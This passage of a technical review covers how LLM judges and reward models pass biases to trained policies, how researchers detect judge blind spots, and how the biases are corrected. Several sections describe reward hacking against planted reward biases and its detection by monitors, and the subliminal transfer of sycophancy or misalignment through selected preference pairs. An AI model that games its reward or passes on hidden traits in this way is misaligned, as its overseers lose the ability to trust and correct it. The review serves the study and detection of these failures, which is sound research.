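| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
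| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a new student. This extra step barely weakened the preference. A developer who knew only which model had written the data would not suspect a connection with the judge.

The preference doesn't seem to come from judges recognizing their own students' answers. The judges did about as well as guessing when the researchers asked them to identify those answers, but a small classifier trained for the purpose told the three students apart 82% of the time. In a separate test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, which cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing their format cut it to 9.8%. The effect was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

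### From a judge's labels to a policy

In the main leakage experiments, the students copied the teacher's text, so the experiments show what a judge likes but not how its labels affect a model trained on them. None of the experiments that follow varies a judge's self-preference while holding its accuracy fixed, so it is still an inference that self-preference in the labels makes a policy write like its judge. Researchers have instead measured whether a policy moves towards some preference of the judge that labelled its data.

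The closest test is a smaller experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained Mistral 7B on text written by people, then had it write two answers to each prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini each chose between the answers, and the researchers trained one policy on each judge's choices using DPO, with no separate reward model. The leakage score was 5.2%, meaning a policy's win rate was roughly 11% higher under the judge that supplied its labels than under the other judge. For students trained to copy the judge's text, that difference was about 62%.

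A verdict on two of the policy's own answers carries much less of the judge's style than an answer written by the judge, so a weaker effect is expected. The study reports results for only one pair of judges and gives no margin of error for this score. It also can't show which of the judge's preferences the policy learned. A policy that had learned Gemini's preference for markdown would get a positive score even if Gemini had no special preference for its own text.

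In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) studied which brands models recommend. The policy was Tulu 3 8B, which its developers trained with DPO on answers rated by GPT-4o. For product categories where GPT-4o recommended one brand and Tulu's base model favoured another, Parikh asked Tulu to choose between the two at each stage of its training. DPO shifted Tulu's choices towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points (90% interval: 2 to 14).

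The preference data contained almost no comparisons of brands, so the policy must have generalized from a broader preference or acquired its brand preferences in some less visible way. It is harder to tell whether those preferences were specific to GPT-4o. Parikh found wide agreement across 102 models on which brands to recommend, so labels from another judge might have shifted Tulu's preferences in the same direction. Parikh also had to test a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that had labelled the data.

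Researchers have also repeated training with different judges. *DRT* (2026) trained a visual reasoning model separately with each of four judges, which scored its reasoning against reference solutions as part of the reward. Final accuracy was almost the same with all four, between 66.7% and 67.5%, but answer length varied more. The references left the judges little room to favour familiar mistakes, so the result is reassuring mainly for pipelines that use references. In Zhou's experiment, which had no references, the gap between approval and accuracy was smaller with a judge from another model family than when the policy judged itself. But that judge was also stricter from the start, so the difference in family may not explain the smaller gap.

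A reward model can add its own preference for text from the language model it was built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a slight preference of this kind in reward models trained on either of two datasets. It also tested 17 reward models by using them to train a Tulu policy with PPO. Several that scored well on the benchmark but came from a different starting model from the policy did little to improve it. A developer who chooses an unrelated reward model to avoid self-preference may therefore lose some of the benefit of training.

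### Models that reward themselves

Self-rewarding training uses one model as both judge and policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. The updated model repeats the process. The model improved over the rounds at following instructions and judging answers, though the researchers expected the gains to level off.

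A model that judges only its own answers has no other author's text to rank them against, but it can still favour the answers most familiar to it. Each round of training then starts from a policy that gives such answers more often. *CREAM* (2024) reports that the gains for models of about 7 billion parameters can shrink after several rounds. The paper suggests that bias builds up in the rewards, and it proposes a training method that relies less on labels that change from one round to the next. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the shrinking gains don't show which bias is responsible.

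*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) measured such a bias more directly, mainly in models that revise their own answers using their own feedback. Across six model families, the models overrated their revised text. The revisions became more fluent but not necessarily more accurate, for example in translation. Larger models were less prone to this, and external feedback reduced it. Revision doesn't change a model's weights, so the study doesn't show that training makes the bias permanent.

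*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to argue about moral questions, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The model became more decisive in style, but its judgment didn't improve. Its answers also grew longer, even though a length penalty cancelled the judge's preference for long answers. The preference for decisiveness may be specific to this judge or common to language models, and the experiment didn't include an unrelated judge to test which.

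## Hidden traits in preference labels, and biases the reward model already had

Anyone who reads enough labelled pairs can notice that a judge keeps choosing longer answers or answers in its own style. Reading the pairs helps much less when the judge passes on a trait through choices between answers unrelated to that trait. It also doesn't help when the bias comes from the language model the reward model was built on rather than the labels.

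### A love of cats, passed on through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it. In the original 2025 experiments, a teacher model instructed to love an animal wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer the same animal. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could also happen when the biased model only judges.

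The student and the judge were separate copies of Qwen2.5 7B. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge had a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of its input) saying, for example, that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. The researchers scored each list c by

score(c) = log p(c | cat prompt) − log p(c | neutral prompt),

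where p is the probability the judge gives to the list. The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. They then trained the student on up to 30,000 such pairs with DPO.

For comparison, they trained a control policy on pairs chosen with the neutral prompt alone, and a "swapped" policy on the cat judge's pairs with the labels reversed. They asked each policy to pick its favourite of five animals, with many wordings of the question. In the second round, the trained policies wrote new lists, the judge chose among them, and training continued. The table gives the shift in preference for the judge's animal, on the paper's own scale. The last two columns show the gap between the normal and swapped policies.

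| Judge's animal | Normal labels against control | Swapped labels against control | Gap, round one | Gap, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The labels moved the policy in the expected direction for cats and lions, but hardly at all for pandas. The paper's claim in its abstract that traits strengthen over repeated rounds held when the student imitated the preferred lists, where the gap for lions grew from 2.3 to 3.7, but not under DPO, where the gap shrank for all three animals. The margins of error cover only the variation between questions, not how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

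The paper describes each preference label as a single bit of information, but the judge also chose which lists went into the pair. Choosing the best and worst of five lists has 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits, so each pair could carry somewhat more information than the label alone.

A bigger limitation is that the method needs the judge's probabilities for the whole list, with and without the cat prompt. Most developers instead ask a judge which answer is better. When the researchers did something similar, asking the judge to choose the list that matched its "inner preferences", the trait did not pass as intended. The normal policy favoured the judge's animal more than the swapped policy did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Anything below 50% is an effect in the wrong direction. When the judge was also fine-tuned to love its animal, the figures were 84%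 for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. So labels can carry a hidden trait, but these results give little evidence that ordinary verdicts do.

### What the judge's scores responded to

Subtracting the neutral score also makes the trait easier to pass on, because it removes everything the biased and neutral judges have in common. Kim and Choi put that common part at 96–99.6% of the judges' effect in their experiments, but they left it in for their GRPO runs. In those runs, the student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and the reward was the full log-probability its own starting model gave each list.

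The students were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers gave each judge a favourite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. Training changes a student's preferences for many reasons, so they paired each run with another in which the judge preferred a different animal, and measured how far the two students' preferences diverged.

Paired students diverged in the same direction as their judges in 18 of 46 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. The researchers could not establish an effect in the other 28. Where they did establish one, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed between paired students by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.18. When the researchers sampled answers in twelve combinations, the students' stated choices shifted in two, but neither shift was statistically significant after correction for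 the number of tests.

The hidden signal was quite mundane. Judges gave lists of invented words higher scores when the words shared letters with the name of the animal in their prompt. The animal also made judges favour larger or smaller numbers, in a way unrelated to its real size. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of these number preferences in place, so they came mainly from the animal's name appearing in the prompt, not from any liking for the animal.

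To test whether this signal caused the transfer, Kim and Choi split the reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed. In two combinations, they removed the second part and trained again. The policies changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared.

### Why a judge's preference may not reach the student

A judge can hold a preference without passing it on. To a first approximation, the gap between the paired students' preferences changes in one training step by an amount proportional to

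the sum over answers of d(c) × k(c).

d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for answer c. The other factor, k(c), measures how much more likely the student becomes to write c when its preference shifts towards the first judge's favourite animal. Suppose the first judge prefers elephants and scores lists full of the letter h higher than the second judge does, so d is positive for those lists. Training on them makes the student favour elephants only if k also tends to be positive for them. If d and k are unrelated, their products cancel out, and if they tend to have opposite signs, the student can move away from elephants.

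Kim and Choi saw this separation directly. They fine-tuned some judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and reversed only the preference. These judges still preferred the right animal on new comparisons, but their scores for the students' lists differed much less, and in three combinations they did not reproduce the transfer. Judges from the other model family and larger judges with 8 billion parameters also gave scores that depended on their animal, but they did not favour the same lists as the student's own judge. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from these judges in any combination.

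They then made judges favor rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the students still wrote only meaningless lists. By the end of training, the student's description of its own manner had shifted measurably in six of twelve combinations, but two of those shifts were away from the judge's trait. The choices implied by the students' probabilities moved by at most about one percentage point. A developer who asked only whether the judge liked rudeness could not have predicted these results.

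### Hidden traits in real preference data

Traits can pass between model families when the data is ordinary text. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) start with an existing preference dataset and select from it without changing its labels. They measure how much a system prompt describing a trait increases a teacher model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, then keep only the pairs with the largest increase. In one example, a student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish.

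Their explanation is that a model's log-probabilities have a fairly simple structure, so each preference pair pushes the student slightly towards or away from almost any trait. The push from one pair is too small to notice, but the pushes add up over thousands of pairs selected to push in the same direction.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the method to pick 25,000 of 740,000 real preference pairs, with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model as the teacher. Compared with DPO on random pairs, DPO on pairs selected for sycophancy made the teacher and four unrelated models more sycophantic, and DPO on pairs selected for misalignment made them more misaligned. A biased model could therefore pass on a trait just by choosing which pairs to keep, even if every label is sound.

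In the older set-up with lists of numbers, Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that best explained a dataset. They could recover prompts naming the teacher's animal even from data that had barely changed the student. The trait was in the data, but the student had not picked it up through ordinary training.

Researchers dispute how robust this kind of transfer is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that when students imitated a teacher's numbers, transfer depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. Transfer vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt, close to the 9% baseline.

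*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that hidden traits transferred with every adapter size tested and with full training, once the learning rate was tuned and the student had enough data. Full training needed up to a million examples. With DPO on pairs of number lists, the trait barely transferred with 26,000 pairs but clearly transferred with 250,000. A small experiment that finds no hidden trait is therefore weak evidence that a large training run won't transfer one.

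### Values that come with the base model

The language model that a reward model is built from already has preferences, implicit in the probabilities it gives to different words. Fitting the reward model to labels changes those preferences only where the labels bear on them. If the labelled pairs rarely set freedom against friendship, the training loss does little to change how the reward model ranks the two.

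*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It ranked possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" by the reward each model gave them. Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", which psychologists group under "agency". Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family", grouped under "communion". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. A developer who chose a base model for its accuracy would also get one of these preferences without choosing it, although neither preference is an error.

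The ten reward models differed in size and training data as well as in base model, so the researchers looked for the same difference in the base models themselves. They found it in the word probabilities of a small Llama and a small Gemma, both before and after instruction tuning. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right, similar to the implicit reward in DPO. For a word with probability p under Gemma and q under Llama, they calculated

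½ (p + q) × (log q − log p).

A word with a probability of 10% under Gemma and 50% under Llama scores 0.48, while a word that both models almost never use scores almost zero. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally widened with model size.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. A reward model based on Qwen leaned even more towards communion, and it still differed from the Llama version after 100,000 pairs.

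Two published reward models still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developer trained them with a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values. Christian and colleagues did not train policies against any of these reward models, so the size of the effect on a policy is unknown.

### Separating the judge from the base model

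Suppose a developer uses a Llama judge to label data for a reward model based on Llama, and the reward model favours agency over communion. The preference could come from the judge or the base model. Replacing both with Gemma would change the result without showing which replacement mattered. To separate the two causes, the developer needs to have both judges label the same pairs of answers, then train each base model on each set of labels. The table illustrates possible results with invented numbers, each showing how far the reward model scores an agency answer above a communion answer.

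| | Reward model based on Llama | Reward model based on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a Llama judge | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Labels from a Gemma judge | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Here, changing the judge moves the score by 0.6 points with either base model, and changing the base model moves it by 0.4 points with either judge. Comparing only the two matched combinations would show a difference of 1.0 points, but not how much of it came from the judge and how much from the base model. The developer also needs several training runs of each combination to tell these effects from chance.

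In practice, the effects of the data and the base model may not simply add together. *RewardBench 2* paired each of five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with each of two datasets, the Tulu preference data, which GPT-4o labelled, and Skywork. On factual questions, the Tulu data gave higher accuracy with every base model, by 8.5 to 12.9 points, while changing the base model on the same data changed accuracy by at most 6.3 points. On mathematics, switching from Tulu to Skywork lowered accuracy by 5.5 points with one base model and raised it by 7.1 with another, so the effect of the data depended on the base model. These scores are the best from several runs. The comparison separates the effect of the data from that of the base model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because the datasets also contain different prompts and answers.

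When only one judge is available, reversing its labels, as Magistrali and colleagues did, is a cheaper check. Reversal should flip the labels' contribution to the reward model's preferences and leave the base model's contribution unchanged. If a reward model favours agency by 0.8 points with normal labels and 0.2 with reversed ones, half the difference, 0.3, comes from the labels and the remaining 0.5 from elsewhere. This assumes that the two contributions add. Reversed labels also teach the reward model to prefer worse answers, which could change its other preferences.

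Adding more labels from the same judge can also help show whether a bias came from the judge or the base model. A bias from the base model should usually shrink, as most of the gap between Llama and Gemma did, while a bias from the judge should settle at the judge's own log-odds. But the Qwen result shows that a base model's bias can also persist, so persistence alone isn't enough to attribute a bias to the judge.

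A bias found in a trained policy has a third possible source, the policy's starting model. To trace the bias, a developer would have to vary the judge, the reward model's base model and the policy's starting model, which takes eight combinations with two options for each. None of these studies ran that comparison, or the smaller one with two judges and two reward-model base models on the same pairs.

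## How blind spots are detected

Someone has to notice an error before a developer can trace it to the judge, the reward model or the policy's starting model. The usual check is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. A reward model can have high accuracy and still have a serious blind spot.

### What a good accuracy score can hide

A test set labelled by the same judge can't reveal the judge's blind spots, because copying them raises a reward model's score, as in the Tencent study.

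Labels from an independent source remove that problem, but an average can still hide errors in a small category. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, and in 50 of them the worse answer contains a wrong date. A judge is right on 950 pairs, or 95%. It gets 25 of the 50 date pairs right, which is chance, and 925 of the other 950, or 97.4%. A reward model trained on its labels would learn no penalty for wrong dates. A second judge that caught 90% of the date errors and was otherwise identical would score 97%, only two points higher, and the first score has a margin of error of 1.4 points either way.

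Sorting the pairs by category helps if each category has enough pairs. If the judge gets 25 of 50 date pairs right, its true accuracy on dates could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. Narrowing that range to five points either side takes about 384 date pairs, and a random sample would need roughly 7,700 pairs to contain that many. Choosing the categories first and collecting pairs for each takes fewer pairs, but the developer then has to guess where the blind spots are. Yue and Vance found the lost capitals only by counting rejections for each kind of question.

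Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can have very different effects on a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 14B with a specialised judge, RRM 32B, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM 32B collapsed.

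A judge can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, which can be detected by comparing its reasons with a reference explanation. For example, when a user describes freezing during a presentation, a judge may correctly prefer the kinder reply but give its bullet points as the reason. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct verdicts from the judge RRM 32B had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3 14B. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, so this method would miss any blind spot of Gemini's own. The comparison also covers only two judges, which differ in other ways too.

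Other papers also describe accuracy as a weak guide to training. *RewardBench 2* calls it a prerequisite for good results but not a guarantee. Shang and colleagues tried giving more weight to wrong rankings that do more harm in training. Their measure usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can also miss a bias because a trained policy writes answers that the set doesn't contain. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini answered 1,000 prompts with and without a keyword. Four public reward models gave the versions with the keyword lower rewards on average, so they seemed not to favor it. But when the same models scored answers sampled for best-of-N selection, those with the keyword got the higher average reward. This can happen if answers with the keyword are also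 better or more detailed in other ways. Carefully matched pairs rule out such differences. A developer therefore has to test the trained policy's own answers too, as with the length corrections that Lamparth and colleagues studied.

### How many bad labels accuracy can absorb

*Aligning to Illusions* measured how far labels can deteriorate before a reward model's accuracy noticeably drops. The study swapped a random share of the human labels in HH-RLHF, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. Besides accuracy, it measured the reward signal, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

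The signal halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy barely changed at first, falling by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half the labels swapped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

The delay arises because random errors shrink the better answer's lead without reversing it, and accuracy records only which answer is ahead.

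The study then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the reward model trained on clean labels. At 50% corruption, the chosen answers were no better than random picks. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of eight. A rising score therefore doesn't show that a reward model is choosing better answers.

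Random label swaps affect every kind of pair equally, while a blind spot affects some kinds more than others. One variation, closer to a judge's likely mistakes, reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which are the hardest to decide. This nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

Statistical tests that compared corrupted models with clean ones detected even 10% corruption. These tests require a reference known to be clean, which a developer whose only labels come from one judge doesn't have. Asking the judge to reconsider its labels can't replace that reference. When the experimenter told 13 language models that the answer they had rejected was much better, the median model reversed its choice in 91.4% of trials.

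### Planting errors in good answers

A developer who suspects a particular weakness in a judge can test for it directly by damaging an answer known to be right in a known way and checking whether the verdict changes. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) did this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* with judges that check the reasoning in mathematics solutions. They took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen models and used a program to make four damaged copies of each. The table shows how often three judges accepted the originals and three kinds of damaged copy.

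| Edit to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed, working untouched | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a solution. In the fourth kind of copy, the program deleted the last quarter of the reasoning, which lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the same wrong number ran through the whole solution, even though that solution contains more errors. They seem mainly to check whether the working and the answer agree.

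The measured false-accept rate therefore depends on which kind of error the developer plants. A policy's wrong answers usually follow from its own faulty working, so the last row is closer to the errors a judge grades in training. A developer who altered only the final line would measure a false-accept rate of 34% for Qwen3.6 instead of 54%.

The test needs several hundred solutions and no human labels, and Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judge for reasoning publish its results. They did not check by hand whether each altered number affected the later steps, so some of the edits the judges accepted may be harmless slips. Such slips don't explain why the judges were more lenient towards the consistent wrong answers.

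Language models can insert errors that a simple program can't. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to add errors in reasoning, facts, coherence or instruction-following to answers. The researchers read a quarter of the altered answers of each type and revised the model's instructions until they were satisfied. They also included edits that shouldn't change the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a testing tool, likewise combines rewrites that violate the grading criteria with rewrites that only change the length. Both kinds are necessary, because a judge that marked down every edited answer would pass a test made only of errors. These tests find only the blind spots that someone thought to test for.

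### Searching for biases nobody has listed

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a judge's unknown biases. The search starts with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs with known winners. A second language model, the teacher, rewrites the losing answers to exploit one of these biases. The judge under test then chooses between the answers and explains its choices. When it chooses wrongly, it explains its reasoning further, and the teacher identifies any new bias the explanations suggest. To confirm a candidate bias, the teacher rewrites the losing answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, to exploit it. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias is added to the list and the search continues, for up to four rounds.

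The method confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models. One was a preference for new or unusual information. Rewriting answers to trigger the confirmed biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, and Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%. The rewriting rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The number of biases is less certain than the overall effect, because any rise in the error rate, however small, counted as confirming a bias. Length may also explain much of the effect. On another benchmark, the rewritten answers raised two judges' error rates by about 21 points on average, but by only about 2 points after the researchers cut the answers back to their original length. The researchers conclude that length is not the main cause, but the test can't settle this because the cuts may have removed the biased text along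 with the extra words.

The search also needs pairs with known answers and a teacher that can recognise the bias, and it can still miss biases. One round on a quarter of a large dataset found 12 biases in a Mistral judge, while a round on the full dataset found 27.

A developer can also search the reward model itself for biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model suggest features that were common in high-scoring answers. Other models then added each feature to existing answers with as few changes as possible. The search kept features that raised the reward but made answers worse according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which served as the standard of quality. It produced 17 candidates for a leading Skywork reward model, and 10 held up on new prompts.

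One of the ten was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search found through a typing error in one sampled answer. More worryingly, when users asked about events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, although Claude preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2.5-point lead corresponds to a 92% chance of being preferred.

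This method can't find a bias that the reward model shares with the judge used as the standard. If a developer used the same judge that labelled the training data, the search would reveal where the reward model disagrees with that judge, but not where it has copied the judge's mistakes.

### Separating bias from misjudgement

A judge that chooses the worse answer may be swayed by its style or may not know which answer is right. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate these causes by considering only the pairs that a judge first gets right. They then add one of 12 biases to each pair, for example by putting a citation in the worse answer, and calculate

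bias sensitivity = right verdicts that become wrong / verdicts that were right at first.

The 18 judges tested included seven reward models. Two of these had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.0% and 83.1%, but their bias sensitivities were 11.4% and 23.3%.

Some verdicts change for no systematic reason, so changes from wrong to right matter as well as changes from right to wrong. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, 1,087 right verdicts became wrong and only 118 wrong ones became right, which is clear evidence of bias. For the less sensitive of the two reward models, the counts were 288 and 243. With all the biases pooled, that difference could be due to chance, and much of that model's 11.4% may be plain inconsistency.

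The benchmark requires existing human preferences and covers only the biases on its list. Gemini 2.5 Pro rechecked most of the edited pairs, and the researchers dropped those where its choice differed from the human one. This removed pairs whose quality the edit had changed, but it would also remove pairs where the planted bias had led Gemini to the wrong choice. By design, the measure excludes errors caused by a lack of knowledge, although these also do harm in training.

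### Watching for the start of reward hacking

The methods so far test a judge or reward model on prepared answers, but developers can also watch the policy's answers during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested such monitoring by planting biases in the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if it found a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a friendly closing phrase. The total was the reward for a Qwen3 4B policy, with no separate reward model. The researchers could therefore compare the reward with and without the planted bias at every step.

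Hacking was counted as starting at the first step where the bonus made up a large enough part of the reward and enough of the top-scoring answers had the feature. The step used for each run was the most common result across 12 combinations of thresholds. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already common in good answers, so that ordinary training reinforced both.

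An ordinary benchmark could have failed to reveal the planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, the policy rewarded for self-praise on instruction-following tasks scored higher than a policy trained without the bias (10.5 against 8.5), but it scored lower on a strict test of following instructions (23.7% against 33.3%).

The researchers then gave detectors the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. One detector was an agent built for the task. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis and narrowed down the date. Another was Claude Opus, working as a general coding agent. The third was a fixed monitor that read three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, but did not see the scores.

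| Planted bias and task | Start of hacking | Purpose-built agent | Claude Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Favoured words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Favoured words, health | 91 | 86 | 110 | missed |
| Friendly tone, health | 68 | 75 | 90 | missed |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | 450 | missed |

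The purpose-built agent found hacking in every run, and its dates were off by 20 steps on average. Its largest error, 82 steps, came in a run where the format spread so gradually that the 12 threshold combinations gave dates from step 301 to step 443. The fixed monitor missed the hacking in three runs, half of the total, and a version that could also see the scores missed it in the same three.

These delays don't show how quickly a detector would catch hacking during training, because the detectors examined each run after it had finished and could use answers from the end to decide what to look for at the beginning. All six runs contained hacking, so the scores don't show how often a detector would raise a false alarm. Detectors also sometimes dated the hacking correctly but explained it wrongly. The purpose-built agent described the friendly closing phrases as padding with commentary, which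 could lead a developer to look for the wrong fault in the judge.

Each planted bias also visibly changed the text. A policy that makes arithmetic mistakes its judge overlooks may show no change in style for a monitor to notice. To detect that kind of hacking, a developer needs ground truth that isn't used in training, such as the answer key that Zhou kept hidden from the judge.

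## How the judge, the labels or the training can be corrected

A developer who has found a blind spot can repair the judge, correct its labels, or change the policy's training. Repairing the judge works only if the judge can identify the better answer once the bias is removed. Correcting the labels requires trusted labels for a set of examples that resembles the rest of the data. Changing the training requires another source of information about the judge's errors, such as a second model that identifies them.

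### Warning or retraining the judge

The easiest correction is to change the judge's prompt. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried two such changes on three judges and seven biases. One warned the judge about a particular bias before it compared the answers. The other had the judge give a verdict, review it for that bias and then decide again.

The review improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. On pairs testing for length bias, Gemma 4 26B chose the right answer 76% of the time before the review and 92% after it. The review helped less with fake citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose a wrong answer with a fake citation in 106 of 500 pairs. The review corrected 28 of these verdicts, while the advance warning corrected 62. In its review, the judge typically identified the citation as fake but still described its verdict as unbiased.

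Both prompts named the bias. A general question about "any systematic bias" worked nearly as well for most biases, but on the length pairs it raised Claude's accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, while naming length raised it to 98.6%.

The study also tested a model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to detect four biases. On three new biases, its feedback lowered accuracy in five of nine cases, by 1 to 2.6 percentage points, and raised it in three. Yin and colleagues attribute the losses to the biases being new to the detector. But its feedback made all three judges less consistent when the answers changed places, even though position was one of the biases it had been trained to detect.

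Zhou and colleagues retrained the judges. They had GPT-4o add losing answers to existing preference pairs, each containing subtle errors and displaying a chosen bias, such as a confident tone. GPT-4o then checked that the original winner was still better, and the researchers dropped the 11.9% of cases that failed. They trained a Qwen judge with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. They also trained two reward models to score the winning answer above the original loser and all the added losers at once. The table shows the results with and without the added answers. As before, bias sensitivity is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when a bias is planted.

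| Model | Extra answers | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, planted bias | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | No | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen judge | Yes | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen reward model | No | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen reward model | Yes | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama reward model | No | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
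| Llama reward model | Yes | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

Bias sensitivity fell by about half or more, but accuracy also fell, by 1.0 to 2.6 points on the original pairs and 2.6 to 4.0 points on JudgeBench. The reward models trained with the extra answers also used a different loss, but the answers alone account for most of the drop in sensitivity. With the original loss, adding the answers lowered the Qwen reward model's sensitivity to 14.4%.

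The retrained models were also more accurate with a planted bias than without one. For most of the biases, the unwanted feature was in the worse answer in both training and testing, so the models may have learned to treat a confident tone or a citation as a sign of a bad answer. A policy trained against such a reward model could learn to avoid citations even when they are useful. Bias sensitivity can't reveal this, because it counts only right verdicts that become wrong. A fairer test would also put the feature in the better answer.

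### Reading and editing the judge's internal signals

A judge can give the wrong verdict even when its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, contain the information needed for the right one. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial pairs make the worse answer look better. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. Without changing the judges, they then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human labels from the activations. The probe was right 84.6% of the time.

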